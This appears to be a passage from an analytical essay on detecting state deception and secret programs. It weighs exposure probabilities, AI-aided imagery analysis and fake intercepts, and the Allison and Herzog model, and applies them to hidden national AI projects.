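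Most other counterdeception work declined from the early 2000s. Bruce gives three reasons. Counterdeception combines intelligence collection, analysis and counterintelligence, so managers never found a natural place for it. Some thought every analyst could now do it, and the agencies lost their specialists. It also had to compete for money with more immediate threats, especially terrorism, while discoveries of major deceptions were rare.

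Bruce wants the agencies to rebuild this expertise. He studied eight major American intelligence failures and found that denial had contributed to all of them and deception to six. But he looked only at failures, so the study can't show how often analysts succeed despite denial and deception. As a veteran of this work, Bruce also has a stake in its survival.

Deception specialists would not necessarily have prevented the failures. India's nuclear tests surprised Washington in May 1998, when the revived counterdeception effort was doing well. That effort had barely begun to decline when analysts wrote the Iraq estimate in 2002, and they were already very aware of Iraqi deception. More training might have helped them test whether deception explained the evidence, but a staff assigned to look for deception might also have made them more confident that it did. Heuer, who favoured creating a counterdeception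 staff, wanted analysts to compare explanations that assumed deception with others that did not.

### How long exposure takes

Analysts may also detect a secret AI program too late. A program with a 30 percent chance of exposure each year has only about a 16 percent chance of exposure over six months, because a 70 percent chance of staying hidden for a year implies about an 84 percent chance of staying hidden for each half.

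AI can improve a great deal in that time. In November 2026 METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. At that rate, time horizons would more than triple in six months and grow almost ninetyfold in 23 months, which is about how long the program would take to reach an even chance of exposure. A hidden program might progress more slowly, since it would probably have fewer chips than the leading companies.

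Building a new data center gives a rival more time to detect a secret program. The largest data centers take between one and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. If the chance of exposure is 30 percent a year, a state that builds for three years has a 66 percent chance of being discovered before it finishes. A state that runs a six-month project in a data center it already owns is much less likely to be discovered. A rival would need to have spies or inspectors in place before the project began to catch it.

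In practice the chance of exposure would change over time, probably rising when the program recruited many people or moved a lot of equipment and falling once everyone had settled into a routine.

### Whether AI helps the hider or the finder

AI should help most with evidence that agencies already have but can't examine in time, such as the unstudied satellite pictures of Pokhran from 1998. Software could now compare every new picture of a site with earlier ones. Kong (2026) reports in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* that China is working on similar tools. Chinese researchers say their system speeds up the analysis of satellite images and can overcome obstacles without human help.

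A faster system that examined ten times as many buildings with the same 1 percent error rate would produce ten times as many false alarms. To reduce them, the system would have to make fewer mistakes or combine the pictures with other evidence.

A state that used AI to produce thousands of false leaks could also use it to fake private conversations. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls a day for every real one of intelligence value. For an eavesdropper who could not tell them apart, only one call in 11 would be genuine. AI also makes it easier for informants to invent plausible secrets and forge photographs or documents to support them. In the past, a fabricator usually needed an intelligence agency's help to produce convincing forgeries.

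Mulligan, a former CIA officer who recruited and ran agents, expects human sources to become more valuable as a result. Someone inside a government might know which phone calls really took place, even without knowing what the callers said. He also thinks AI researchers may have unusual reasons to talk, since many feel conflicted about their work. But CIA officers might not recognise a valuable remark about AI, so he recommends basic training in the subject for all of them.

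Those sources will also be harder to meet. Mulligan describes how a security service could use AI to search camera footage for unusual movements, recognise faces and send small drones after suspected spies. An officer who carefully set a paper cup on the ground instead of tossing it might reveal that it contained a message. But AI could not pick out the spy among all the people who drop litter every day unless the service already had a suspect. Mulligan is probably right that each good source will be worth more, but pervasive surveillance may leave a country's rivals with fewer of them.

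*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar contest over secret nuclear weapons programs. One index, starting at 20, measures how well technology helps states hide such programs, and another, starting at 50, measures how well others can detect them. The hiding index then rises smoothly up to a limit of 120, while the detection index rises in occasional jumps because governments tend to upgrade detection only after a crisis. In the model, a larger advantage for hiders makes discovery less likely, but the chance never falls below 10 percent.

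Allison and Herzog compare two modest upgrades to detection over ten years with three larger ones that start sooner. Their results imply the following shares of secret programs that would escape detection.

| Initial doubling time of hiders' technology | Modest upgrades | Large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 34% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 52% | 26% |
| 7 months | 80% | 78% |

In the model's fastest case, the hiders take the lead after about 13 months, and the larger detection upgrades delay this by only about four months. If more states start secret programs once they see that hiding has become easier, the expected number of undetected programs in a decade rises from 0.4 to 1.44, even with the same technology.

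Allison and Herzog chose these numbers to explore possible futures and do not offer the model as a forecast. The result for the fastest case depends heavily on the assumption that AI speeds up hiding much more than detection. That may be reasonable for slow international inspection agencies, but less so for a rival's intelligence service that can use the same AI models as the hider. METR's doubling time is even shorter than seven months, but it measures growth in the length of the tasks AI can do, which does not necessarily make a program easier to hide.

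The model also covers nuclear programs, which need different materials and equipment from AI programs. A hundred thousand chips will use a lot of power even as AI improves, so large data centers should remain fairly easy to find. But better AI can help researchers train an AI system with fewer chips, and it can replace some of the people who might have leaked information. Secret AI projects are therefore likely to become harder to detect as they get smaller.
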